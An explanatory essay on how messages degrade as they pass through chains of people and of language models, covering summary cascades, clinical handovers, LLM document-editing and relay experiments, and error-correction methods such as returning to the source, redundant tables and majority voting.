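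The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53 per cent of the items in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87 per cent were missing by the tenth. A ministry that received the same detailed report through two long chains might find that the two versions had little in common to compare.

The general tone of a message lasted longer than its details, but it didn't stay the same. The researchers marked each sentence as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards triclosan, and the unfavourable ones survived better. People who considered triclosan risky tended to pass on more of the bad news and less of the good, though the correlation was weak (0.25). The researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, so the conversations may have influenced the opinions. Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard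 (a correlation of 0.55).

Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this loop. When every relay started out worried, a balanced message soon became alarming and ended up reflecting what the relays already thought, much as in the Bayesian chains. A balanced message could also tip strongly one way or the other when the relays were neutral, because small random changes built up. But when the simulated relays held opinions as mixed as the real participants', their final views varied widely.

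### Summaries of summaries

A summary of a summary can lose content because it is shorter or because the summary it was based on was already flawed. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two causes. They took 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, and had online workers shorten them to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and finally 64. Each worker saw only the previous version, and each abstract went through eight such chains. Other workers shortened the original directly to each of the five lengths. The difference in quality between chained and direct summaries of the same length therefore measures the effect of the chain.

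The chain did the most harm to the conclusion, the part most readers want. At a given length, chained summaries stated it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct ones, which were written straight from the original. Less important facts held up better. Of the facts that survived in full in the 64-character summaries, descriptions of the study's participants made up 29 per cent in chained summaries and 14 per cent in direct ones. Conclusions made up 4 per cent in chained summaries and 13 per cent in direct ones. A worker who has never seen the abstract may not be able to tell its main point from a detail that an earlier worker happened to keep.

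In one of the abstracts, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the relationship reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking and other factors. As the summaries in one chain got shorter, this reversal became harder to grasp, and the last summary contradicted the finding. Earlier in the same chain, a worker had also changed the number of women from 173,141 to 173,131.

The claims themselves could explain why this result seems to differ from the forecast experiments, where the claim survived much better than the information about its reliability. "House prices will rise" still makes sense without its caveats, but the coffee finding depends on a qualifier and reverses if someone drops the part about smoking.

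A summary can also keep the right words but lose their meaning. Later steps in the chains were more likely to preserve key phrases but less likely to preserve facts. A checker who looks only for the expected terms could therefore pass a summary that misreports the study.

Chains didn't always do harm. When workers started from the best of the eight summaries at the previous step, they generally preserved facts at least as well as people who worked from the original. The exceptions were the conclusion and the main description of the treatment or habit under study. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a clear summary is easier to work from than a page of jargon. But a careless summary made the ones after it worse.

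Workers who knew more about the subject lost fewer facts when they worked from the original, but in the chains their knowledge made no significant difference. This suggests giving the original to the person who understands it best, rather than leaving the expert until the end. Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases also tended to lose less at later steps than equally accurate paraphrases, which modestly supports asking relays to quote.

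### How a long chain comes to look short

People often leave relays out when they explain how they know something, so the ministry may not know that a figure has passed through ten of them and can't allow for the likely damage. *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) studied this with invented rumours. In one, a friend tells the participant that a bear has escaped from the zoo, and says they heard it from another friend, whose father works there. Participants wrote what they would tell their own best friend, who then asked how they knew.

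In one study, most people who retold a story left out a link when they said where it came from. An accurate answer would have added a link to the chain, because they had heard the story from someone who had heard it from someone else. Of 184 participants, 106 mentioned a credible source, such as a father who worked at the zoo, and 74 of these placed it exactly two steps away, as in "my friend's dad works there", even though many had heard a longer chain. Most of the other participants credited only "a friend" or "someone".

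In a larger study, people dropped a credible source in 36.5 per cent of retellings and invented one in 3.1 per cent. Altay and colleagues used these results to model long chains in which each person hears the rumour from only one other person. The credible source usually disappeared, and about 80 per cent of versions ended with a single, unspecified source like "a friend". The "friend of a friend" with inside knowledge persisted only when each person heard the rumour from at least three others.

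Leaving out links also makes a story more believable. On a seven-point scale, participants gave rumours from a credible friend of a friend an average of 4.11, and those with one more link 3.33. The difference was smaller when the study was repeated, at 3.68 against 3.19. When the ministry is told "the district office reports 340", the figure may have passed through two relays, with a 90 per cent chance of being intact, or through ten, with a 60 per cent chance.

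People sometimes pass on a rumour's source along with the rumour. Altay and colleagues cite field studies of small groups of soldiers and co-workers, whose rumours about their working lives were nearly always true. People in these groups knew one another and said exactly who had told them what, so a listener could judge the original source and hold that person responsible for a mistake.

Information about a message's reliability and provenance matters most to whoever has to check it later. A checker who knew about the officer's doubt would start with the figure of 340, and one who saw the mention of the village head would know whom to call. Without either, the checker can only judge whether 340 sounds plausible.

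### Handovers in hospitals and cockpits

These experiments may overstate the losses in a well-run organisation. The participants had little at stake and no working relationship to protect. None of them could question the original source, and in most of the experiments they couldn't question the previous relay either. People who hand over work as part of their job usually have training, written records and a colleague they can ask. The chains were also short, with one relay for the forecasts, five for the abstracts and at most ten for triclosan.

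Hospitals have tested whether a fixed procedure helps. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes a widely used procedure for doctors changing shifts. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

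After nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada adopted I-PASS, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm to patients by 30 per cent, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* puts the fall in errors at 26 per cent and gives starting rates of 24 errors and four cases of preventable harm per 100 admissions. That would mean five or six fewer errors and about one fewer case of harm per 100 admissions. The figures compare results before and after a whole package, which included staff training and an electronic form, so they don't show how much the restating contributed.

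Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the I-PASS intervention, eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved, but readmissions hadn't changed significantly. It is also hard to get staff to keep using I-PASS. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors.

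I-PASS may also have a gap. None of its five headings explicitly covers how sure the outgoing doctor is of the diagnosis. Graeber and colleagues cite anecdotal reports suggesting that doctors are particularly likely to leave this out.

Aviation relies on a stricter form of restating, the *read-back*. A pilot repeats a controller's instruction, such as an altitude, and the controller listens for mistakes. If a read-back at every step of the ministry's chain corrected 70 per cent of slips, the error rate per relay would fall from 5 to 1.5 per cent, and 86 per cent of figures would survive ten relays instead of 60. But a read-back compares the receiver's version only with the sender's, so it can't catch an error in the figure the sender already has.

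## What language models lose when they pass text on

Researchers can study a chain of language models more closely than a chain of people. They can run the same chain a hundred times, give every relay identical instructions, and ensure that no relay retains an earlier version of the message. In these experiments, models lose some of the same things people lose when retelling, such as caveats. The strongest models tend to produce a document that looks complete but is wrong in parts.

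### Edits that should cancel out

To measure how badly a model damages a document, researchers usually have to pay experts to prepare the correct result of each edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the document it started from, so any difference in content is damage.

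The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents from the web, between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also receives some related documents that it doesn't need. Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model is given only the current documents and an instruction. Ten pairs of edits in a row therefore make a chain of twenty relays, all copies of the same model.

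For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't lower it at all. The method doesn't show which edit of a pair caused an error, and it misses any error that the second edit undoes.

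The 19 models tested lost half of the content on average after twenty edits, and the best three lost about a quarter. The table gives six models' scores out of 100. The fourth column shows what the score would be if each pair of edits did the same proportional damage as the first pair did.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at constant decay | Runs with a severe failure by then |
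|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | under 0.1 | 96% |

A short trial can rank models wrongly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after twenty.

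Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models made all twenty edits to it without loss, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose or text with a varied vocabulary. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting it up or sorting its contents into categories, did more harm than local changes. A team that has seen a model handle code flawlessly therefore has little reason to expect it to do as well with a field officer's report.

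The scores also depend on how much the relay has to read. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after twenty edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Leaving out the irrelevant documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Adding tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered the score slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3, though Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up that a specialist could probably improve. For the ministry's chain, these results suggest keeping messages short and leaving out background material that the next relay doesn't need.

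All these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and the scores will soon be out of date. Only sixteen months separate the versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table.

### A few severe errors do most of the damage

Individual documents deteriorate in sudden drops, even though the average score slides from 94 to 73. In most rounds the document came back almost perfect, and then a single round would lower its score by 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues counted a severe failure whenever a pair of edits took at least ten points off a document's score, and these failures caused about 80 per cent of all the damage.

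Half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs had no severe failure in twenty edits. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that severe failures lowered the scores of the other runs by around 45 points each. Few documents therefore score near the average of 73, and someone who receives one document from the chain needs to know which group it belongs to.

Small trials can easily miss errors of this kind. Claude 4.6 Opus had a severe failure in the first pair of edits about 14 per cent of the time, so a trial that runs one pair of edits on each of ten documents has nearly a one in four chance of showing no severe failures.

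The better models made about as many small errors as the others, but their severe failures came later and in fewer rounds. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest did most of theirs by corrupting it. Counting the entries in a list of 60 villages would reveal that eight were missing, but not that three had their neighbours' figures.

### Why the damage slows down

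The first pair of edits lowered Claude 4.6 Opus's score by 5.8 per cent, but the last lowered it by only 1.6 per cent. After ten pairs the score was 73. It would have been 55 if every pair had lowered it by 5.8 per cent (0.942^10 is 0.55).

The mixture of easy and hard documents probably explains much of the difference, as it did with the easy and hard figures in the arithmetic of chains. The severe failures fit this explanation. If every run had faced the same 14 per cent risk in every pair, 77 per cent of runs would have had a severe failure by the end, but only 50 per cent did.

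Repetition may also play a part. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones. Once a model has lost the details that a particular edit puts at risk, it has less to lose when that edit is repeated. As this explanation predicts, Laban and colleagues found that repeating one edit throughout did less damage than rotating through several. Deletion could have a similar effect by shortening the document, since shorter documents are damaged less.

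Assuming constant decay can give too optimistic an estimate, as it did for GPT 5 over the first six pairs of edits. The model lost 8.5 per cent of its score in the first pair, then over 11 per cent of the remaining score in each of the second and third. It did better than constant decay predicts only after the sixth pair.

In a separate experiment with chains of 100 edits, the damage didn't level off for any of the four models tested. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 points after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100.

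An early check would be worth more to a designer if one error made the next more likely, because it would also prevent later errors. Laban and colleagues describe the harm from longer documents as snowballing, but their figures for GPT 5.4 are not evidence of this effect. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the model's score by about 0.7 points after one pair of edits and 3.6 after ten, roughly a fivefold increase. A small extra loss in every round could make the gap nearly ten times as large over ten rounds, even if no error made another more likely.

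The averages can't show whether earlier errors make later ones more likely, because hard documents would collect several errors even if each error were independent of the one before. A direct test would be to damage some copies of a document on purpose, then send both the damaged and intact copies through the same relay. If the damaged copies pick up more new errors than the intact ones, earlier errors do make later ones more likely.

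### What disappears from a news report

An edit tells the model what to change, but many real relays have to decide what to pass on. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with an invented news report about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They passed the 195-word report through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share "the important parts" with the next, and repeated the chain 100 times.

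The researchers had marked 26 items in the report. On average 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss came in the first twenty relays. Some kinds of item lasted much longer than others:

- The name of the city always survived, and the cost of the project and other main quantities usually did.
- The city council survived in half of the chains, dates in 35 per cent and the result of the vote in 30 per cent.
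- Percentages, quotations, people's claims and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared. Claims and hedges had a half-life of a single relay.

Asking a final copy to rewrite the text for a human reader brought almost nothing back.

The final report was only about 50 words long, so it held more of the marked items per word than the original, which made it an efficient summary. The instruction had allowed the relays to leave things out, but they dropped details that later readers would need to judge the report. In the ministry's chain, the figure of 340 households would have a good chance of lasting for some time, while the village head's role and the officer's doubts could be lost at the first relay. People who retold forecasts also kept the claim and lost the reasons to trust or doubt it.

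Points of view were often lost too. Another text set out three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 relays, on average fewer than one of the three was still recognisable, and 41 per cent of the texts no longer mentioned any trade-off. The final versions tended to present a framework, often with a numbered list, instead of describing what different people think.

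Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested arguments about housing and about a controversial campus speaker. The models preserved arguments for and against about equally well, but they lost more of the weak arguments when these appeared in the same text as strong ones. The environmental case for building apartments kept 34 per cent of its key ideas when it was passed on alone and 14 per cent when it appeared with three other arguments. A minor but valid reservation may therefore be better preserved in a separate message.

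In follow-up experiments with about 200 people each, participants read either an original text or one that had been through the chain. Those who read relayed texts found them more polished and credible, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance in them. How trustworthy a text sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much relaying has damaged it.

### Texts that drift towards the same tone

Language models can make cautious texts more assertive and confident texts less so as they pass them on. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same factual points with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays they all scored close to 4.4, with the hedged originals ending at about 4.3 and the confident ones at about 4.5. A reader at the end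 of the chain could learn almost nothing from the tone about how sure the first writer had been.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had earlier proposed a way to measure such convergence. They ran chains of 50 relays with models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, and recorded the length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity of the texts. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

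final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Texts keep their differences if the slope *s* is close to 1, but end up alike wherever they started if it is close to 0, in which case the chain has a strong *attractor*. The attractor is at the value that the line maps to itself. The sweetener texts kept only about an eighth of their original spread in certainty, so their slope would be close to 0. Their attractor lies near 4.4.

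In experiments by Perez and colleagues, toxicity had stronger attractors than length. Attraction was also stronger when the models had an open-ended task, such as taking inspiration from a text, than when they had to rephrase it. The pattern resembles how Bayesian chains converge to the prior, but measuring it doesn't require assuming that a model has a prior. The measure also describes only one property at a time, and two reports can reach the same tone but still give different numbers of households.

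Facts can keep changing long after the style has settled. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained in the last version, much as key phrases outlasted facts in the chained summaries of medical papers.

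News articles lost facts four or five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Chains that mixed two models and several languages did worst. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the factual score fell to about 5 per cent after ten rounds, or fifty translations. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so these results are weak evidence of how well a leading model translates today.

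A finding about *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, may be more lasting. In a test on thirty articles translated through French, chains run at a temperature close to zero lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. Chains run at a temperature of 1 kept losing facts. With very little randomness, a chain can apparently reach a text that it reproduces faithfully. But the early errors remain, and running the chain again would probably produce the same ones.

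### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, argues that many published results come from the wording of the prompts. One experiment it repeats is a rumour chain by Liu and others (2025), who told each of 15 agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages' similarity to the original fell significantly faster.

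The audit also found no significant difference between giving no such instruction and telling the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two are alike, because the p-value was 0.079 and the estimated difference, though less precise, was four times as large as the one between the first two conditions.

The audit is mainly about whether such simulations reveal anything about people. One objection is that the agents merely paraphrase the text in front of them, while people absorb a story and retell it from memory. This matters less to someone building a chain of models, which may well do nothing but paraphrase. But the instruction affects what is lost there too. Mohamed and colleagues found that models kept more facts when the prompt explicitly prohibited adding, omitting or changing details. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked only for the important parts, so their results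 show little about what a model would lose if it had to pass on everything.

A change of instruction at one relay can matter more than the number of relays. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran an anxious social media post through their chain, and after 100 relays a model acting as judge still classified 96 per cent of the versions as anxious. When one more copy of the model was then told to share the text with a human reader, only 27 per cent of its versions were anxious, and over half were hopeful. For angry posts, the share classified as angry fell from 94 to 59 per cent. A field officer's alarm might likewise survive every internal relay but disappear when the final relay writes the report for the minister.

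A model's error rate depends on the kind of document and the instruction it is given, so a trial should use the exact prompts of the finished chain, including the last one.

### Models that revise one another's answers

Errors can also shrink along a sequence of models, at least by some measures. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes, and then had one or two more models revise each answer. They scored each answer for *hallucination*, meaning fluent statements without factual support. In sequences of three models, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

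Part of the explanation is that later models removed content as well as correcting it. Of the claims the researchers followed from one model to the next, the later model corrected 35 per cent, weakened 19 per cent, deleted 11 per cent, left 21 per cent wrong and made 7 per cent worse. It also spoiled or removed another 4 per cent that had been right. A vaguer answer contains fewer facts as well as fewer unsupported claims.

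The main experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a model's position from the effect of which model it is. LLaMA-3-70B's average score equals the average for the third position to six decimal places, which implies that LLaMA always went last, and GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first. LLaMA might just write answers that score lower. Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order, and when GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.33 or 0.34, compared with about 0.42 when it worked alone. So revision did seem to lower the score, though by less than the main experiment suggests, and it left accuracy about the same.

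Unlike the relays in the ministry's chain, each model in these sequences saw the original question and every earlier answer. It could also draw on its own knowledge of photosynthesis. A relay that receives "340 households" has no background knowledge that would reveal that the officer wrote 430. The experiment shows that models can improve an answer when they have knowledge of the subject, but not that a longer chain corrects errors in a report of local facts. A single model that could retrieve reference documents was still more accurate than the three-model sequence (0.80 or 0.82 in different tables, against 0.77).

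### A much larger figure for error growth

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report results that look far worse in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. According to the April 2026 version of their paper, teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

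The two figures are *trace-level* measures. They use the text that agents produce while working to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and they don't count wrong answers. The paper also defines a *task-level* measure, the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeeded in 37.0 per cent of tasks and single agents in 46.6 per cent, so their failure rates were 63.0 and 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18.

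The larger measure, trace-level amplification, also doesn't help predict which teams do well. Once Kim and colleagues had allowed for other features of the teams and tasks, it had no significant relationship with performance, either on its own (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). In an independent team, the agents never see one another's work. Each sends its result to a program that joins the results without comparing them, so no agent can pass an error to another. The paper still describes the 17.2 for these teams as the result of mistakes that cascade to the final output.

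The results for individual tasks are more useful to a designer. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial research that could be divided into separate parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Part of the loss came from dividing the work unnecessarily. To make one object in the game Minecraft, a team might assign one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object, although a single agent could do all of this in three short steps.

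## What a checkpoint needs in order to correct an error

If a typist has turned 340 into 430, a checker who sees only "430 households" can't recover the 340, because processing a message can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). The checker can only judge whether the message is plausible. In a district of 2,900 households, a report that 3,400 have lost their water must be wrong, but 430 is as believable as 340.

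Even to reject 3,400, a checker has to know the size of the district, which isn't in the message, and knowing it doesn't give the checker the right number. The officer may have written 340 and a typist added a zero, or written 2,400 and a typist hit the wrong first digit. A checker who picks one of these is guessing. To do better, a checkpoint needs access to the source, redundant content in the message, copies that travelled separately, or a test that doesn't depend on the message.

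### Going back to the source

Suppose the checker at the end of the ten relays has the officer's original note. Of 1,000 figures, 401 arrive wrong. Even a careless checker who overlooks 30 per cent of these can replace the other 281 from the note, so the ministry gets 880 right figures instead of 599. Without the note, the same checker could only reject the 281.

How many errors a checker can correct depends on how far back it can go. Only about 32 of the 401 errors arise at the tenth relay, so asking the ninth repairs at most 8 per cent of the errors. The checker can't use the officer's note to correct the officer's own miscount, and has to call the village head or send someone to count instead.

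### Content from which to rebuild the rest

The officer could send a small table instead of a single number:

| Households without water | Wells | Pipes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper village | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Lower village | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Total | 160 | 180 | 340 |

Suppose a relay copies 120 as 210. The lower village's row then adds up to 280 instead of 190, and the pipes column to 270 instead of 180. Only one entry is in both, and both sums are 90 too high, so the checker can subtract 90 from that entry to correct it without contacting anyone. Hamming's codes locate a wrong digit in a similar way, from the combination of checks that fail. If the officer had sent only the four counts and the grand total, the checker would know that something was wrong but not which number to change.

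This protection requires five extra numbers, and a relay can accidentally remove it by shortening the table to "340 households". It is worse if a relay copies 120 as 210 and then recalculates the totals, because the table then adds up to 430 and the error no longer shows. Relays should copy the totals unchanged and leave the adding to the checkpoint.

Digital communication depends on a different kind of redundancy. A long cable weakens a signal and adds noise, so engineers place repeaters along it. An analogue repeater amplifies the noise along with the signal, and the next stretch of cable adds more noise. A digital repeater handles pulses that can have only two values, such as +1 and −1. It picks the value closer to the pulse it receives and sends a new pulse with that value.

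Suppose the noise on each stretch follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the amplifiers exactly make up for the weakening. After ten stretches with analogue amplifiers, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.79, and a receiver misreads about 10 per cent of the pulses. With digital repeaters, a pulse changes value only if the noise on a single stretch exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens to about 3 pulses in 10,000 over all ten stretches.

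In a digital signal, the redundancy comes from the values the sender never uses. A pulse of 0.8 must be damaged, and the obvious correction is +1. Household counts have no unused values like this, since 341 is as valid as 340. Place names have them if there is an official list, because a checker can replace a misspelt village name with the nearest name on the list, provided no two villages have similar names. But when a digital repeater chooses the wrong value, the pulse it sends is as clean as a correct one.

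### Three copies and a vote

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His main tool was the *majority element*, which receives three yes/no signals and passes on the answer that appears at least twice.

Suppose the officer sends the report on the road by three separate messengers, each of whom gets it wrong with probability *q*. The vote goes wrong in two ways:

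- All three copies are wrong, with probability *q*³.
- Exactly two are wrong. This can happen in three ways, each with probability *q*²(1 − *q*).

Together these come to

3q² − 2q³

For *q* = 0.05 the result is about 0.7 per cent, so the vote removes most of the errors. But whoever counts the votes can also slip. If the element reverses its answer with probability *ε*, the final answer is wrong when the vote fails and the element works, or when the vote succeeds and the element doesn't:

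ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³)

With *ε* at 1 per cent, the final error rate is 1.7 per cent. However good the copies are, it can't fall below *ε*.

*Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (Oestereich and Galvão, 2018) reviews later versions of von Neumann's scheme, which run several copies of a computation in parallel. Errors increase during each stage of computing, and a stage of voting then reduces them. This upkeep must be constant because, according to Gács (1986), stored information decays unless something actively maintains it.

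The ministry could do something similar with three relays at each of ten stages. Each relay reads all three versions from the stage before and passes on the majority answer, with the usual 5 per cent chance of reversing it. The majority changes only if at least two relays reverse it at the same stage. After ten stages, the majority answer is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a single chain. If the same thirty relays formed three separate chains with one vote at the end, the answer would be right 75 per cent of the time.

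When the message is a number, a vote is more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. If 340 goes through three separate chains of ten relays, at least two copies arrive intact 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 60 per cent for one chain. But in nearly all the remaining cases the three figures differ, because independent errors rarely produce the same wrong number. The ministry then knows it has to ask, whereas a single chain would deliver a wrong figure 40 per cent of the time with no warning.

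### How much noise a vote can withstand

A vote does more harm than good if the element itself is too unreliable. Subtracting *q* from the final error rate gives the change that the vote makes, which factorises as

(1 − 2q) × [(1 − 2ε)(q² − q) + ε]

For *q* below one half, the vote helps only if the expression in square brackets is negative. Since *q*² − *q* never falls below −1/4, this requires *ε* < (1 − 2*ε*)/4, which simplifies to von Neumann's threshold, *ε* < 1/6.

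An element can be below the threshold and still be of little use. Sun plots the case of *ε* = 0.1, where the vote improves only copies that are wrong more than about 15 per cent of the time and makes more accurate copies worse. Larger votes tolerate more noise, and Sun's general formula gives a threshold of about 23 per cent for five inputs.

Evans and Schulman, whose proof Sun works through, found a limit for any arrangement of three-input elements, whether or not they take a vote. Like a relay in the yes/no chain, each element passes on at most (1 − 2*ε*)² of the information it receives, and three inputs can at most triple the number of routes at each stage. Information can survive many stages only if

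3(1 − 2ε)² > 1

which requires *ε* to be below about 0.21.

Cleaning up a signal is also easier than computing with it. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) reports that von Neumann's design for general computation needed elements that fail in fewer than about one in 137 operations. Later researchers raised this limit to one in six for circuits in which each element feeds only one other.

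All these results assume that faults are independent. The term 3*q*² comes from multiplying one copy's error rate by another's, and Evans and Schulman multiply the losses along each route. Neither step is valid if the faults are linked. Suppose each copy is wrong 5 per cent of the time, as before, but a fifth of those errors affect all three copies at once, perhaps because the messengers copied the same smudged note. The vote then fails 1.5 per cent of the time, twice as often as before, and adding more messengers could not bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

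The models also assume that an element errs equally often whatever its input, which Oestereich and Galvão call unrealistic in many situations. The relays that tend to turn "closed" into "open" violate this assumption. When the road is closed, a chain of ten such relays is right 48 per cent of the time. A vote among three such chains is right 47 per cent of the time, because voting amplifies the more common answer, which here is the wrong one.

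### Tests that don't depend on the message

A checker can test some claims without seeing another version of the message. If each household needs 100 litres of water a day and a tanker carries 10,000, then 340 households need four tankers. When a relay writes "three tankers", a checker who redoes the sum finds both the error and the right answer. But if 340 had already become 430 earlier in the chain, the relay and the checker would both get five tankers, and the checker would miss the error because redoing the sum tests only the calculation, not the numbers used in it.

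The second attempt also has to differ from the first in a way that keeps it from repeating the same error. When Baily recomputed the position of χ Cephei, he made the same slip as the two people before him. For a program, the equivalent of using a different method is testing a case whose answer the tester knows independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a test with the forgotten angle would have exposed the shared fault even if all the programs had agreed.

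A failed test doesn't locate the fault, but anyone can run the test again after the repair to guard against a mistaken correction like the one the *Nautical Almanac* printed. For the household count, the test is to have the first tanker driver count the households that come for water.

### What happens when relays guess

Brashears and Gladstone studied relays who correct a message using only the message itself (*Error correction mechanisms in social networks can reduce accuracy and encourage innovation*, 2016). Brashears gives the details in a report to the US Army Research Office (*Testing the Effects of Error and Error Correction in Human Social Networks*, 2015).

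The experiment began with ten sentences of 13 to 16 words from popular books. Each of 490 students saw ten sentences, one at a time for five seconds each, and typed each one after a five-second blank. The next student in the chain saw what they had typed. Each chain had eleven relays, and each sentence went through ten or eleven chains under each set of conditions.

Some students had to copy exactly what they saw, including mistakes, while others had to reproduce the intended meaning and so could correct errors. Some chains used standard English and others used text-message abbreviations such as "C u l8r". Raters then scored how similar in meaning each version was to the one before it and to the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. Several people rated each of the 8,178 pairs of sentences, for a total of 37,490 ratings.

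Correction raised similarity to the original by about 16 points. It worked best in standard English, where corrected versions lost less than five points between the first relay and the eleventh. Corrected versions of abbreviated messages fell from just under 70 to just over 50. Standard English has more letters than it needs (Shannon put its redundancy at roughly 75 per cent), so a reader has more evidence of what the original said.

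The 16-point estimate probably overstates the benefit, because it compares versions with the same number of changed characters. People who rephrase a sentence tend to change more characters, and each changed character was associated with a loss of about 1.2 points. When Gladstone repeated the experiment with online workers, correction added about 16 changed characters, which at that rate would cancel the whole gain. Brashears and Gladstone didn't report the unadjusted averages, so the real size of the gain is unclear.

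Correction also made the results of long chains less predictable, though the evidence for this comes mainly from standard English. The researchers measured how much similarity scores varied between chains that started from the same sentence. In standard English, their fitted model implies that corrected chains varied less than copied ones for the first five relays and more from the sixth onwards. With abbreviations, correction had no clear effect on the variation between chains, and it reduced the variation in how much changed at each step.

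One original sentence described a group discussing the differences between philanthropy and volunteering during a session on service. In one chain, it became a debate among philosophers on the same subject. In another, the members of a group discovered during "group service" that they weren't very close.

If someone receives "Tye sqme lohic", the damage is obvious. If they correct it to "The same tonic" instead of "The same logic", the error remains, but later relays have no reason to doubt it because the phrase is sound English. A failed repair thus turns an error that any later checker could detect into one that only a checker with another source can find.

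A second version of the message doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In another experiment by Gladstone, each relay after the first stage received two versions of every sentence and had to produce one. Brashears interprets the results as a substantial reduction in drift, but Gladstone's direct comparison found no significant difference in how far the sentences ended up from the originals. Gladstone counted changed characters, not changes of meaning, so this is weak evidence either way. Also, when two versions differ, there is no majority to show which is right, so the relay still has to guess or ask.

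### Marking the gap

A checker without the means to correct an error should therefore mark the gap or send the message back. Suppose a smudge has made the middle digit unreadable in a count of 340 households. If the checker guesses and writes 380, every later relay receives a legible but wrong number. If the checker writes "3?0", the ministry knows that the figure lies between 300 and 390, and can send enough water for 390 households while someone calls the officer.

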